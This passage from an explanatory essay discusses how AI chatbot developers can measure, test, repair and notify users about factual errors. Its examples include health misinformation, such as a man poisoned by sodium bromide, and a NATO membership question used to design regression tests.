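The two figures are compatible because a long answer can have fewer errors and still contain at least one. Suppose every answer makes ten claims, and errors occur independently. If the share of wrong claims falls from 15 to 10 per cent, a drop of a third, the share of answers with at least one error falls from 80 to 65 per cent, a drop of 19 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show how most answers to hard questions can still contain a mistake after a large fall in the share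 of wrong claims.

User reports are also a poor sample of a chatbot's errors, since people flag only the mistakes they notice. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that fluent, confident writing gives users no sign that anything is wrong, so errors that would otherwise lead to complaints go unreported. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. A developer can look for unreported errors by having a grader check a random sample of live answers against the web.

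Once a developer knows about an error, it can add the question to its pre-release tests, much as it replays old conversations through a new model. The danger is that it repairs only the question in the test. Copilot's answer that NATO has 30 members, when it has 32, could lead to these tests:

| Question | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| How many members does NATO have? | The repair failed |
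| How many countries belong to NATO? | The repair works for only one wording |
| Is Sweden in NATO? | The model has learned a number without the fact behind it |
| How many members does the European Union have? | The repair has damaged a different fact |

A developer can also hold back some of the reported errors to test the repaired model, much as the Open Data Institute kept one set of its questions private. Suppose a developer has 200 reported errors and uses 100 to guide its repairs. If the new model avoids 80 of those but only 20 of the 100 held back, most of the improvement is specific to the errors used for the repairs. Reporting only the first result would greatly overstate how much the model had improved.

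### Telling people who already have the wrong answer

None of these repairs helps someone who has already read the error and acted on it. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what answer he had received.

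Many readers of a faulty newspaper article never see the correction either. But the article is public, so a librarian, a rival newspaper or the person it misdescribes can find both the error and the correction. Normally only the user and the company can see a chatbot's answer. When Google removed the liver summaries, people who repeated their search saw ordinary results where the summary had been, which is closer to deleting a story without notice than to correcting it.

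DeVerna and colleagues recommend that people have a right to obtain records of their health conversations to show a doctor. They also want harmful exchanges reported to a system like the one for drug side effects, where separate reports can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would see. They don't expect companies to report problems against their own interest, so they want independent researchers to have access as well.

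In November 2026, British health charities including Liver UK (2026), Macmillan and Cancer Research UK asked the government for safety standards for AI health information and for monitoring of its effects on patients.

Only the company that runs the chatbot could tell most of the affected users about an error directly. It could search its records for answers containing the error and send those users a correction, as a carmaker writes to owners about a faulty brake. But it would have to search private conversations, and it would miss people who had deleted theirs or used the chatbot without an account.

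If the company wrote to everyone who had received a flagged claim, it could also create new errors. The grader in the earlier example wrongly flagged only one correct claim in 20, but 70 of the 150 claims it flagged were true, so nearly half of the company's withdrawals would have been mistaken. A person would have to confirm each error before the message went out, which is worth the effort for a wrong drug dose but not for a misspelt name.
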